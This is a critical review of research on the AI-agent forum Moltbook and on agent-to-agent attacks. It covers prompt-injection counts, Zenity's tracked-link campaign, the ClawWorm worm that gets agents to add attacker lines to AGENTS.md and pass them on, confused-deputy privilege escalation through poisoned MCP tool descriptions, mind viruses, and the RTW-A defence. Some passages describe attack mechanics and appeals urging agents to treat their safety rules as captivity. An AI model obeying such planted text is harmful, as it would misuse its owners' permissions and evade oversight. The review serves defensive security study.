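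The paper's best-known claim is that none of six viral themes, among them Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, started with a clearly autonomous account. Li could classify the originating account by timing for only four of the six. Only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. In the most convincing case, Li traces the theme to Moltbook itself rather than to an agent or its owner. Before the outage, 17.2% of posts used "my human" or a similar phrase, and Moltbook's skill file had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

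*Autoreflection* argues for agent authorship using three early accounts that posted in patterns no human could plausibly have kept up and accurately described their own software in comments. Three hand-picked accounts can show that some agents wrote for themselves, but not how many. There is still no trustworthy estimate of the share of posts that humans wrote.

Whether a human or an agent wrote a post matters less for the security of agents reading the forum than the headlines suggested. Even Li, who dismisses the viral stories as human performances, accepts that tens of thousands of agents were reading and responding to each other's output. An agent whose owner chose its personality and topics still puts strangers' posts into its context and may act on them with the owner's permissions. Human-written posts are no safer for it to read, and most prompt injections start with a human. Authorship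 matters much more for claims about how ideas spread between agents. If one person runs twenty accounts that repeat an idea, the idea hasn't passed from agent to agent, and a reproduction number calculated from those posts would be meaningless.

### How closely the agents read each other

Zerhoudi and colleagues gathered the profiles of more than 120,000 agents, 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments for *Form Without Function* over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March. Much of this came from software that probably read nothing. About two in five posts were automatic commands to mint a cryptocurrency token. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in an early set of about 406,000, nearly all on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

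Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether comments engaged with the posts they answered. They used a language model trained on human debates and social media conversations to classify how each comment related to its post. It found support in 34.2% of cases, rephrasing in 1.3% and conflict in 0.01%. The other 64.6% had no argumentative connection, though some of these comments may still have responded to the post, as a joke or a thank-you does. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier's accuracy on text written by agents is unknown. These caveats are less likely to explain the near absence of conflict, and a group that almost never objects is unlikely to correct a false or hostile post.

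The paper's other evidence for inattention varies in quality. Comments and posts shared only 3.2% of their combined vocabulary by one of its counts, and 0.69% by another. The measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined, so a short comment on a long post always scores low. A comment of 15 different words, all taken from a post with 100, would score only 15%. The 3.2% figure is hard to interpret without the same measurement from a human forum. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, which suggests automation, but a language model can easily read a post and answer it in that time.

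In 85.6% of Moltbook threads, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. An idea that needs several rounds of persuasion would have had few chances to spread, although an instruction that works on first reading needs no conversation.

Li measured human influence by word count and found that it halves within about 0.6 steps down a reply chain. In threads begun by irregular accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 16 in a reply to a reply. Li suggests that manipulation on such a forum may therefore limit itself, but 16 words are enough to pass on an instruction.

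None of these figures measures *k*, the number of new agents that an infected agent reaches. Comment counts overstate the audience where scripts post without reading. They also miss any agent that reads a post and then saves a note or runs a tool without writing anything on the forum.

### Moltbook since February

On 25 February Moltbook began hiding new posts until the sender solved a maths puzzle meant to prove that a machine was posting. In the following week posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The puzzle may not have caused these increases, because Moltbook loosened its advice on following other agents at the same time, but it did not keep spam out. It also didn't show that a machine had written the post, since a person could have a model solve the puzzle and then publish their own words.

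Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. The site was still running on 1 October 2026, when Exame collected 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments from it. It still used a puzzle to screen out humans and recommended that agents visit every 30 minutes. Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents that day, but only 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified human owner. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, count only about 185,000 active agents, which produced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

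The agents have moved toward more practical subjects. Between the viral phase and the period from June to September, posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6% of Exame's sample, and posts about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. Posts about the religion Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. That drop may be exaggerated. Li found the religion in only about 0.5% of posts before the outage, so Exame's early sample may not have been typical, or the two may have counted differently.

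Far fewer accounts now write most of the posts. The ten most active wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's recent sample, compared with 6% in the viral phase. An attacker who took over one of those ten accounts would control, on average, about one post in twenty.

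## Hostile posts on Moltbook and whether agents acted on them

A hostile post on Moltbook does harm only if an agent reads it and follows its instructions, and it spreads only if that agent then repeats it to others. Most published figures count posts that contain an attack, because posts are public and easy to collect. People often quote these figures as if they measured how many agents read, obeyed or repeated an attack.

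### How many posts carried an attack

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, made one of the first counts of hostile posts on Moltbook. They collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and classed 506 of them (2.6%) as prompt injections, but they don't explain how they identified these. Their main example was a post with a request hidden inside tags, which asked any agent that read it to upvote the post and follow an account called Hackerclaw. An account called thehackerman had posted 60 such messages, nearly all identical.

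In *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) says that one actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection that researchers observed. But the most prolific account, thehackerman, wrote only 12% of the 506 posts containing prompt injection. The claim seems to be based on a much smaller set of comments. An account named AdolfHitler wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for Moltbook's API, and 18 of the 21 matches for manipulative wording. The abstract of the *Risk Assessment Report* gives these shares as 61% and 86% without the totals, and concludes that such manipulation is effective. However, the researchers did not test whether any agent complied, and they collected only about 1% of the comments on the site.

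Tran may still be right by accident. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs found that the accounts thehackerman and Hackerclaw, probably run by one person, published 7,179 spam posts on 31 January. Of these, 1,884 contained a hidden request for upvotes and follows, nearly four times the number of injection attempts Riegler and Gautam found across all accounts. If their sample had included all these posts, a single operator would have made about 80% of the injection attempts in it.

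Broader definitions produce much larger numbers. 10a Labs had a language model classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February, and it labelled 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative (12.88% of all posts), a category that covered flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. When specialists checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model most often about this category. The model labelled only 1.48% of posts malicious, and a security specialist reviewed those separately. Some offered free access to an AI model through an outside server, whose owner could then read everything the agent sent to the model. Others gave instructions for joining a project that would run unknown code on the computer of the agent's owner. The malicious category also included posts that did not attack agents, including one of its largest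 clusters, in which two accounts predicted the collapse of civilisation.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.4% of posts contained action-inducing language. Its closeness to the 18.28% from 10a Labs is a coincidence. The measure counts advice to install a backup tool whether the tool is useful, badly written or malicious, and agents on a technical forum give each other such advice all the time, so the figure is not a rate of attacks. It still matters for security because a hostile instruction is harder to notice on a forum where nearly one post in five tells the reader to do something.

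Automatic searches can also mistake discussion of an attack for the attack itself. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts and comments from the Simula archive for patterns typical of seven kinds of attack. Their main example of a prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it. Other agents could have run the code, but the post was also a bug report.

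| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | Malicious posts | 1.48% |
| Riegler and Gautam | Prompt injections | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven kinds of attack, in posts and comments | about 4% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% |
| Manik and Wang | Posts with action-inducing language | 18.4% |

Some attacks are replies aimed at a single agent, so counting posts misses them. The identity security company Permiso, now part of Okta, ran an agent called Rufio that posted warnings about malware on a site for OpenClaw add-ons. An account named samaltman replied to one warning with instructions meant to make Rufio delete its own account. SecurityWeek reports that Permiso also found agents running financial manipulation schemes, including attempts to inflate cryptocurrency prices.

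The people behind the accounts were probably responsible for much of the hostile posting on Moltbook. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most prolific manipulators had been instructed to behave that way. Manipulation was most prominent at the start, and spam and cryptocurrency posts later increased.

### How many agents saw one

None of these studies had a record of which agents fetched which posts. The best available evidence is a description of Moltbook's feeds in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by Zenity Labs. Zenity Labs is the research arm of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable.

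Moltbook instructed agents to request the 15 newest posts when checking their feed. In the "general" community, where most activity took place, cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds and pushed other posts down the list. Zenity Labs says in one place that an ordinary post stayed among the newest 15 for less than a minute, and in another that it stayed visible for five to ten minutes. An agent that checked every 30 minutes would have at most a 1 in 30 chance of seeing a particular post by the first estimate, and between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 3 chance by the second. Many agents probably checked less often, since Moltbook suggested doing so every few hours.

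A large number of hostile posts may therefore reach few readers. Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January, but an agent that requested the newest 15 posts would have seen at most 15 of them. The flood would have been more effective at pushing other posts out of view than at getting its own posts read.

Some posts stayed near the top of the "hot" list for more than 17 days, so agents that browsed the list kept fetching the same text. Zenity estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes to enter the top ten. The open database briefly made it possible to edit a post already on the list, which would have required no upvotes.

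### Zenity's experiment with tracked links

Zenity also ran the closest thing to a field test of whether agents obey instructions in posts. Its researchers published Moltbook posts linking to a website they controlled and counted the visits. The first post, written by hand in the style of a prompt injection, received five upvotes and several comments, and brought some visitors to the site. A reworded version received no votes or comments. The researchers could not tell whether the new wording was worse or fewer agents happened to see it.

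To test the wording separately, the researchers saved copies of Moltbook's list of newest posts and replaced one post with a draft of their own. They had their own agents, running on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models, read the altered list instead of the live site. The agents largely ignored simple injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed hard for engagement. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. Posts did best when they told a story, ended with an open question, or discussed subjects such as heartbeats and add-ons. Zenity suggests that these subjects worked because the agents' contexts already contained the same terms. It gives no success rates, so the size of these differences is unknown.

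The live campaign promoted an "agent mesh", supposedly a way for agents to coordinate. Moltbook limited how often each account could post and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. The researchers got around this by running several accounts and using software to vary the text and make the accounts upvote each other. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's own accounts, and 19 comments from others. In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries.

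Zenity Labs treats each IP address as an agent that read a post and decided to follow the link, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it the same way. But an IP address identifies an internet connection, so several agents on one company's network can share an address, and an agent on a laptop can use several in a week. People reading Moltbook could also have clicked on the link, as could crawlers that copy websites for search engines and researchers. Zenity counted only requests that came through links in its posts, but it doesn't explain how it told agents from other visitors. It also refers to "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion, but claims more than 1,000 in its results.

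Many of the visitors were probably agents, since the lab agents also followed links. If so, a stranger's post could make agents contact an outside server. This is a weakness because the server's owner can change the content there after the post has passed any checks on the forum.

Opening a link is a normal part of reading a forum, and an owner who asks her agent to keep up with Moltbook may well want it to do this. A visit therefore doesn't show that the agent disobeyed her, or that it would have run a command or given away a password. Zenity correctly says that a malicious actor could have embedded far more harmful instructions, but it did not test whether agents would follow them.

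The experiment also can't establish what share of agents obeyed, because nobody knows how many read the posts. If 1,000 agents followed the link, that would be half of 2,000 readers but only 1% of 100,000. A comparison with links posted without persuasive text would have helped to show how much of the effect came from the wording.

Zenity Labs also noticed other agents publishing variations of its posts, and cites three examples. This is some evidence that agents pass on what they read. But an agent could take up the topic of an agent mesh without promoting Zenity's link. The link would have spread only if these variations kept it and brought in new visitors, and Zenity doesn't report whether they did.

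### Whether appeals to liberation worked better

Many hostile posts told agents that their safety rules were a form of captivity and urged them to think for themselves, without asking for any specific action. Such appeals are a type of social engineering, which made up 31.9% of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues detected in *Agents in the Wild*. Commands for Moltbook's API made up 61.5%, and prompt injection 3.7%. These shares measure how often people tried each method, not how often it worked, so they don't support the abstract's claim that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

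Zhang and colleagues judge the attacks' success by scores and comments. Attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and received about twice as many comments. The four highest-scoring posts on the site, with 586,000 to 731,000 points each, were all appeals of this kind. The researchers conclude that philosophical appeals were the most effective attacks and that Moltbook's ranking system amplified them.

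The scores are doubtful for several reasons. The highest is about 27 times the number of agents in the data. The voting flaw in the bug report mentioned above may have let one agent cast many votes at once. Three of the four top posts came from accounts among the four most prolific commenters, who together wrote 28% of all comments. A manifesto calling for a "total purge" has 65,306 points in the report by Riegler and Gautam, but what appears to be the same post has only 190 in *Agents in the Wild*, which uses a later version of their archive.

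A few extreme scores can also change the averages a lot. The figures in *Agents in the Wild* imply that about 5,600 posts counted as attacks. Two posts with 730,000 points each would raise the average of a group that size by about 260 points, which is the entire difference between attack posts and other posts. The typical attack post may therefore have scored no higher than other posts.

Fake votes could still expose agents to a post by moving it up the "hot" list, but they would not show that agents found it persuasive. Even a genuine upvote doesn't show that an agent changed its behaviour.

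The replies to attack posts are better evidence of whether agents acted on them. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of these replies as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17.0% as philosophical engagement, with most of the rest neutral. They see the philosophical replies as a weakness because the agents treated an attack as an interesting topic instead of a threat. This may be too pessimistic, since an agent can discuss whether it should obey humans and still obey its owner. The study did not follow what the agents did afterwards, so the 4.9% does not measure obedience either. An agent may agree in a comment and do nothing, or carry out an instruction without commenting.

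One Moltbook account tested agents' obedience more directly by hiding a request in a part of a post that browsers don't normally display. The request asked agents to reply with a particular code word, so each reply containing the word would have identified an agent that followed the hidden instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe the post but don't say how many agents replied this way, which would have been a better measure of obedience than any of the scores.

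10a Labs also reports that philosophical and identity themes attracted disproportionate engagement, and warns that harmful posts written in the same style may reach more agents. Its engagement data are mixed. Among posts with more than 50 comments, those about consciousness and subjective experience averaged 101 upvotes, those about the ethics and governance of autonomous agents averaged 6, and those about agents working overnight averaged 233. *When Agents Talk* explicitly leaves open whether exposure to harmful posts changed any agent's behaviour.

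### Whether agents passed hostile posts on

Repeated text on Moltbook is poor evidence that a message spread from agent to agent. Zhang and colleagues found an identical command to mint a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 account names, but they attribute the repetition to a coordinated operation.

In an appendix to *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, dated up to 18 March 2026, for messages that independent agents had passed on. They first removed posts from a long-running cryptocurrency spam campaign, leaving about 700,000. They then kept the roughly 35,000 that contained phrases associated with spreading a message, changing an agent's identity file or injecting instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these as actual attempts to spread a message. Those posts made up roughly 0.3% of the 700,000 and came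 from only about 400 authors.

For each attempt, the researchers searched for posts with the same links or unusual names, identical runs of ten words, or a similar overall meaning. The three methods produced essentially the same groups of posts. In each group that at first looked like an outbreak, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts.

The clearest example was an invitation to post in a community called m/askmoltys. It included instructions for agents to add the full invitation to all their future posts and to save this rule in memory, so an agent that obeyed would have kept spreading it. Most of the copies came from seven accounts that posted at matching intervals and probably belonged to one person. A few other agents followed the instructions and posted the invitation, but these posts stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that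 the message travelled at most one hop.

The timing supports a slightly weaker conclusion. It is good evidence that R, the average number of new copies each copy led to, was below 1, but it can't rule out a few copies of copies. If R were 0.3, for example, a hundred posts by the seven accounts would lead to about 30 copies by other agents, 9 copies of those, and then about 3 more. Most of these later copies could appear while the original accounts were still posting, and activity would still die out soon after they stopped.

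Crustafarianism, the lobster-themed religion, was a partial exception. One account wrote most of the posts promoting it, but other agents were more active than in the m/askmoltys case, and some continued for a short time after the main account slowed down. The religion's posts asked agents to run an installation command that replaced their identity and memory files with versions containing its teachings, which could have made them lasting converts without any persuasion. Agents other than the main promoter wrote fewer than ten posts containing the installation instructions, so the new files apparently did little or nothing to make agents spread the command. Some of the other agents' activity may have come from owners who had read about the religion in the news and told their agents to join.

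Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a light study, and it could have missed several kinds of spread. Its first filter looked for explicit language about spreading, so it may have missed ideas that agents adopted and repeated in their own words. The researchers also removed spam, which made up half the archive, and with it anything that spread through those posts. They searched posts but not comments or private messages, though Permiso's experience shows that attackers also used replies. An agent could also have saved a hostile instruction in its memory and acted on it elsewhere without posting again. One Crustafarian post asked agents to carry the message to Discord, Slack and their owners' social networks, where a search of Moltbook would not find it.

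Because of these gaps, small or hidden outbreaks could have been missed, but a large one that depended on agents reposting an explicit message would have been much harder to miss. The same researchers also had little success making messages spread on their own replica of Moltbook. They point out that an attacker on such a forum may have little reason to build a self-spreading message, because any post can already reach any agent. It may be easier to flood the site with automated posts, as Hackerclaw did. Self-spreading messages would be more useful against agents that an attacker can't reach directly, such as those inside a company that only read messages from other agents.

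## ClawWorm and other worms that pass between working agents

In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on unmodified OpenClaw. Morris II, the 2024 email worm, had spread only between assistants that its inventors wrote. Zhang, Wei and colleagues published the paper in March and later revised it, renaming the worm AgentWorm, adding a fifth model and raising the number of trials from 1,800 to 2,250. The overall success rate fell slightly, from 64.5% to 63%.

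### From a chat message to a startup file

The worm depends on AGENTS.md, a file of working instructions that OpenClaw loads into the system prompt at every start. In a shared chat channel, an infected agent greets a newcomer with what looks like routine setup advice and asks it to add some lines to its own AGENTS.md. Once the newcomer has done so, deleting the message does not remove the infection, because the lines are already in the file.

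The lines contain a task for the agent to carry out whenever it starts and an instruction to pass the same advice to agents it meets. The harness loads them with the rest of the file at the next restart. The agent then carries out the task, and when somebody speaks in the channel, it adds the payload to its normal reply.

None of this exploits a software bug. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model treated its action as a legitimate change to its setup.

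The researchers tried three ways to get the lines into AGENTS.md. The message could contain them, link to a web page that contained them, or recommend an add-on package (a "skill") that made the change. They also tried three tasks: collecting information about the owner's computer, wasting her computing budget, and fetching new instructions from the attacker's server. The last task lets the attacker change what infected agents do without infecting them again.

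### What the trials measured

The test agents ran on one computer with separate files and settings, and could communicate only through a relay that imitated chat channels. Four of the five models ranked among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The fifth was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. Each combination of model, route and task had 50 trials. A trial succeeded only if the payload was in the second agent's AGENTS.md, its task ran after a restart, and the agent's reply to an innocent prompt in a new channel contained the payload.

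| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Add-ons worked best overall, even against models that were fairly resistant to attacks through messages and web pages. However, the researchers installed the add-on packages in advance, so the 82% rate may not account for agents that would have refused to install one. None of the models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the rates are a poor guide to agents that run on those companies' models.

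An infected agent could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. Retrying helped even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, raising the success rate from 22% on the first attempt to 40%.

An agent can spread a worm by saving the payload and passing it on, even if it never carries out the attacker's task. The definition of success also requires the agent to run the task, which is stricter than necessary for measuring spread. Kimi-K2.5 saved the payload in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the task in only 48%, often because it refused the command after the restart. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the worm without running its task "asymptomatic carriers". They estimate 2 new infections per infected agent in each cycle by multiplying the full success rate of 40% by an assumed five contacts. Using the 55% rate instead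 would give 2.75.

The researchers also tested how far the worm could travel in chains of up to five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 by direct message. An add-on or a web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, but each infected agent has to write a direct message again. Over several hops, the messages changed from a coordinator's orders to a colleague's suggestions, and the instructions became vaguer. Once the payload was in AGENTS.md, though, it survived five restarts in all 90 tests, and no agent removed it.

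### The 40,000 agents that nobody infected

The paper's abstract mentions more than 40,000 active OpenClaw agents, a figure that describes how popular the software was. The researchers infected none of those agents, but used the figure as the population in a projection. In that projection, between 37% and 58% of agents stay infected even if owners clean half of the infected ones in every cycle. The first version projected that every agent would eventually catch the worm, because it assumed that nobody would ever clean one.

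The projection depends heavily on the assumption that each agent meets five others per cycle. Many of the 40,000 agents may talk only to their owners. With one contact per cycle and the same rate of clean-up, the projected outbreak dies out. The researchers expect a real outbreak to be slower than their tests suggest, partly because other conversation would distract agents from the payload and people in the channel might notice a strange request.

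A related worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate harness made by Nous Research, so the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but an adapted version got past it and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

### Warnings, command limits and sandboxes

Many owners write safety rules into their agents' files. On the four models used for the defence tests, general advice to be careful cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and explicitly forbidding changes to configuration files on the advice of strangers lowered it to 37%. When a forbidden change had already reached AGENTS.md, the file contained both the owner's rule and the attacker's instructions, and the model often followed whichever was more specific.

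When OpenClaw's controls limited agents to a few harmless commands, the recorded success rate fell to zero, but only because the attacker's task could no longer run. The payload still got into AGENTS.md in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the limit, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool. Agents passed it on in 70% of trials, compared with 76%. An owner who checked only for suspicious commands would not notice that the agent was still infecting others.

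Sandboxing stopped the worm because OpenClaw discards the isolated environment when the session ends, along with any change to AGENTS.md. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites this result as evidence that the worm can be stopped. Sandboxing would presumably also discard changes the owner wanted to keep.

Few owners seem to use sandboxing. In April 2026, the researchers examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub and found that none enabled it. Of the 36 files that were backups of owners' own settings, 29 required authentication to contact the agent, but this does not stop a hostile message from a peer that is allowed to write to it. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the finding is not surprising because OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default.

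### Borrowing another agent's permissions

In ClawWorm, each infection gives the attacker another agent much like the first. An attacker can gain more if the second agent has permissions that the first one lacks. Yildirim and Kultekin tested this in *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026. Their agents were connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn how to use it, so whoever writes the description can include instructions that the model will read.

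In Yildirim and Kultekin's tests, Agent A reads a poisoned tool description and writes text carrying the attack into a shared channel, such as Slack, GitHub or email. Agent B later reads the channel as part of its normal work. The researchers wanted to test whether the attack could trigger actions with B's permissions, so they count it as successful only if B then makes an unintended tool call. Counting how often B read the text would only measure delivery, because B's job is to read the channel. Even a summary of the text in B's reply could be ordinary work. An unintended tool call is much better evidence that the attacker changed what B did.

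The attack succeeded in 21 of 26 tests, and at least once in every channel tested. Results varied with the model and with how the agent's context was set up. All the tests ran in sandboxed environments, and 26 are too few to give a precise success rate.

The authors call this a two-hop model, but the first hop runs from the tool description to Agent A, so the text passes between agents only once. The test counts as a success even if B doesn't pass it on. The 21 successes show that an attack can cross from one agent to another, but not that it would keep spreading as ClawWorm did.

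Suppose agent A can post in a company's Slack and agent B can pay its invoices. An attacker publishes a tool with a poisoned description. A reads the description and posts a Slack message about an urgent payment, which B reads and pays. The attacker has never contacted B, has no password for the payment system and may not know that B exists. Every access check works correctly, because A is allowed to post in Slack, B is allowed to read Slack and make payments, and the payment service receives B's valid credentials.

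This is the confused deputy problem, with B as the deputy. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, cited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which studies the same failure in agent software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents make the problem harder. A model's decision depends on its prompt and on chance, so the same request may fail once and succeed the next time. Authority is spread over people, agents and services. The request also arrives inside a document or message, where an access check won't detect it as a request.

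*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train language models to question the authority behind a prompt, which makes it easy to get a model to misuse its access on someone else's behalf. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a search agent that had no tool for unlocking the front door but could ask a smart-lock agent to do it. The search agent was malicious in the main test, but an attacker could also get a benign one to make the request by planting text in its search results.

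When one agent hands another a task, the software can send the original limits along with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices, and the agent passes an injected payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance system could have refused if the request had included that limit. This is harder on a shared channel because there is no handoff; one agent posts a message, and another decides what to do about it.

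To know how much damage a hostile text could do through A, an owner therefore has to check the permissions of every agent that reads what A writes. Yildirim and Kultekin recommend giving each agent as few permissions as possible, tracking where text came from, requiring approval for sensitive actions and logging every tool call. In the example, the approval step would have to be at B, because nothing A did looks sensitive.

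### Stopping stored text from coming back

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, built their own worm and then designed a defence called RTW-A. They tested the worm on three open-source harnesses, which they don't name because the maintainers were still working on fixes. A single message infected three agents in a row, both within each harness and across different harnesses. In another test, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages got a more powerful agent to run commands, another case of the confused deputy problem.

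The worm hid in files like OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md, which the harness reads on a schedule. Models obeyed text in such files more often than text in identity files, though Zha and Wang describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower". They think the difference arises because the harness presents scheduled tasks as a message from the user. They report that both models in their comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but don't say how many trials they ran. These experiments show that the attack is possible on several harnesses, but not how often it would work on current models.

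Removing an agent's permission to send messages kept it from infecting others, but it stayed infected. If it instead lost permission to write files, it didn't keep the worm but could still pass it on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also took away most of what makes an agent useful.

Zha and Wang therefore target a sequence of events instead of any one permission. First, someone writes text from an untrusted source into a file *f*. Later, the harness loads *f* into the model's context. Then the model takes a high-risk action, such as running a command, changing its configuration or messaging another agent. In symbols, with W for the write, R for the read and A for the action, the forbidden sequence is

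W(*f*) → R(*f*) → A.

Days may pass between the write and the read, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss the connection. RTW-A has the harness label untrusted text and keep the label for as long as the text exists. It then breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of text:

| Text | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity and policy files | The agent can't change them while it is running |
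| Ordinary working files | The harness won't load a labelled file while the model can still take high-risk actions |
| Long-term memory | New notes go into a separate store, and only structured entries that pass fixed checks return to the context |
| Web pages, emails and messages from other agents | The model may read them, but then loses its high-risk actions |

A separate program may still check a labelled file, because it returns only a limited result, such as an error code, and the file's text never reaches the model. The memory checks cover an entry's format, source, scope, authority and expiry date. A free-form note telling the agent what to do in future would fail these checks.

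Under these rules, an agent could read ClawWorm's setup advice but could not add the lines to AGENTS.md or repeat the advice to a peer. Because the rules depend on where text came from, they would apply however the advice was worded, even if it spread by persuasion alone.

### The theorem and its limits

The theorem, called "No Persistent Worm Propagation", states that no text controlled by an attacker can complete the forbidden sequence, through any series of agents or files. It requires that:

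- the harness checks every loading of text into the context and every high-risk action;
- labels survive restarts and stay with a file if its name changes;
- the system starts from files that someone has verified as clean;
- everything a model writes after reading untrusted text also counts as untrusted;
- only a mechanism outside the model can remove a label.

The proof has two cases. If the attacker's text has already been saved to a file, the harness won't load it. If the text comes straight from outside, such as in a peer's message, the model reads it but can no longer take any high-risk action that would save it or send it on. The first case is slightly overstated, because the harness can load a labelled file once the model has lost its high-risk actions. The conclusion still holds, since the model can't then use those actions to spread what it reads.

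The theorem shows that a harness that perfectly enforces these rules has no persistent worms, but it can't show that any real harness enforces them perfectly. A single unchecked way of loading a file would break the guarantee. Zha and Wang acknowledge that agents with direct access to the file system would need further controls from the operating system.

The proof also assumes that the harness refuses high-risk actions, but the design lets an owner approve them. An owner who approves a hostile request completes the forbidden sequence. This is a realistic worry, because one OpenClaw user, who complained that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, loosened the approval setting.

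A company might also decide to treat its internal Slack as trusted. In the invoice example, B would then read A's message and still be able to pay. If B's harness treated the channel as untrusted, the same rules would stop the payment even if A had no protection. The guarantee covers a group of agents only if all of them run under these rules.

The theorem covers only worms, so an agent that is safe from them can still be wrong and cause harm without taking a high-risk action. For example, a hostile web page can make an agent give its owner a false summary, which the owner may act on or paste into another agent's chat. A false statement could also get into long-term memory if it has the right format and passes the other checks.

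It is unclear how much RTW-A would interfere with ordinary use. Zha and Wang tried it on one of their three harnesses and say it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but they haven't published measurements of speed or of how many tasks agents could still complete. It would interfere a lot with forum use, because messaging other agents counts as a high-risk action and an agent that had just read Moltbook would need its owner's approval for every reply.

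## Mind viruses: ideas that agents persuade each other to pass on

ClawWorm arrives as setup advice, and an agent can spread it without having any view on its contents. In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues published a study of mind viruses, which instead spread by persuading agents to pass them on. A mind virus may also change the behavior of agents that adopt it, for example by making them abandon their work.

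Two of the four authors, Sam Zimmerman and Jack Lindsey, work at Anthropic, and the other two, Vassilis Papadopoulos and McNair Shah, were in its fellowship programme. These ties could bias the paper's comparison of Anthropic's Claude models with competitors' models, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out best. Sonnet 4.6 also judged which agents were infected in the first experiment. But the paper reports many successful infections of another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, and the researchers published their code and transcripts for others to check.

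### A team of six coding agents

In the first experiment, six agents took tasks from a queue and worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. Five of them could write files, run commands and send private messages to the other agents. The sixth could only send messages. This agent was seeded, meaning that its system prompt contained the idea and an urge to spread it.

The researchers had Kimi K2.5, an open model, rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over about nine generations, and kept those that spread best. Claude models refused to write the prompts. Two of the ideas, whale conservation and the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The harmful ones were AI supremacy over humans and the global dominance of a single country, which the researchers tried with China, the United States and Germany.

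Near the end of a run, the software warned the other five agents that it was about to wipe their contexts, and gave them one last turn to save what mattered to them. The judge model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that retold a whale story and asked others to pass it on scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a conservation project.

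This strict test of belief does not measure spread well. An agent that relayed the idea to everyone without embracing it would count as uninfected, even though it would be doing what an attacker needs. An agent could also score 3 without telling anyone about the idea. Because each idea had its own scoring rules, small differences in score between ideas mean little.

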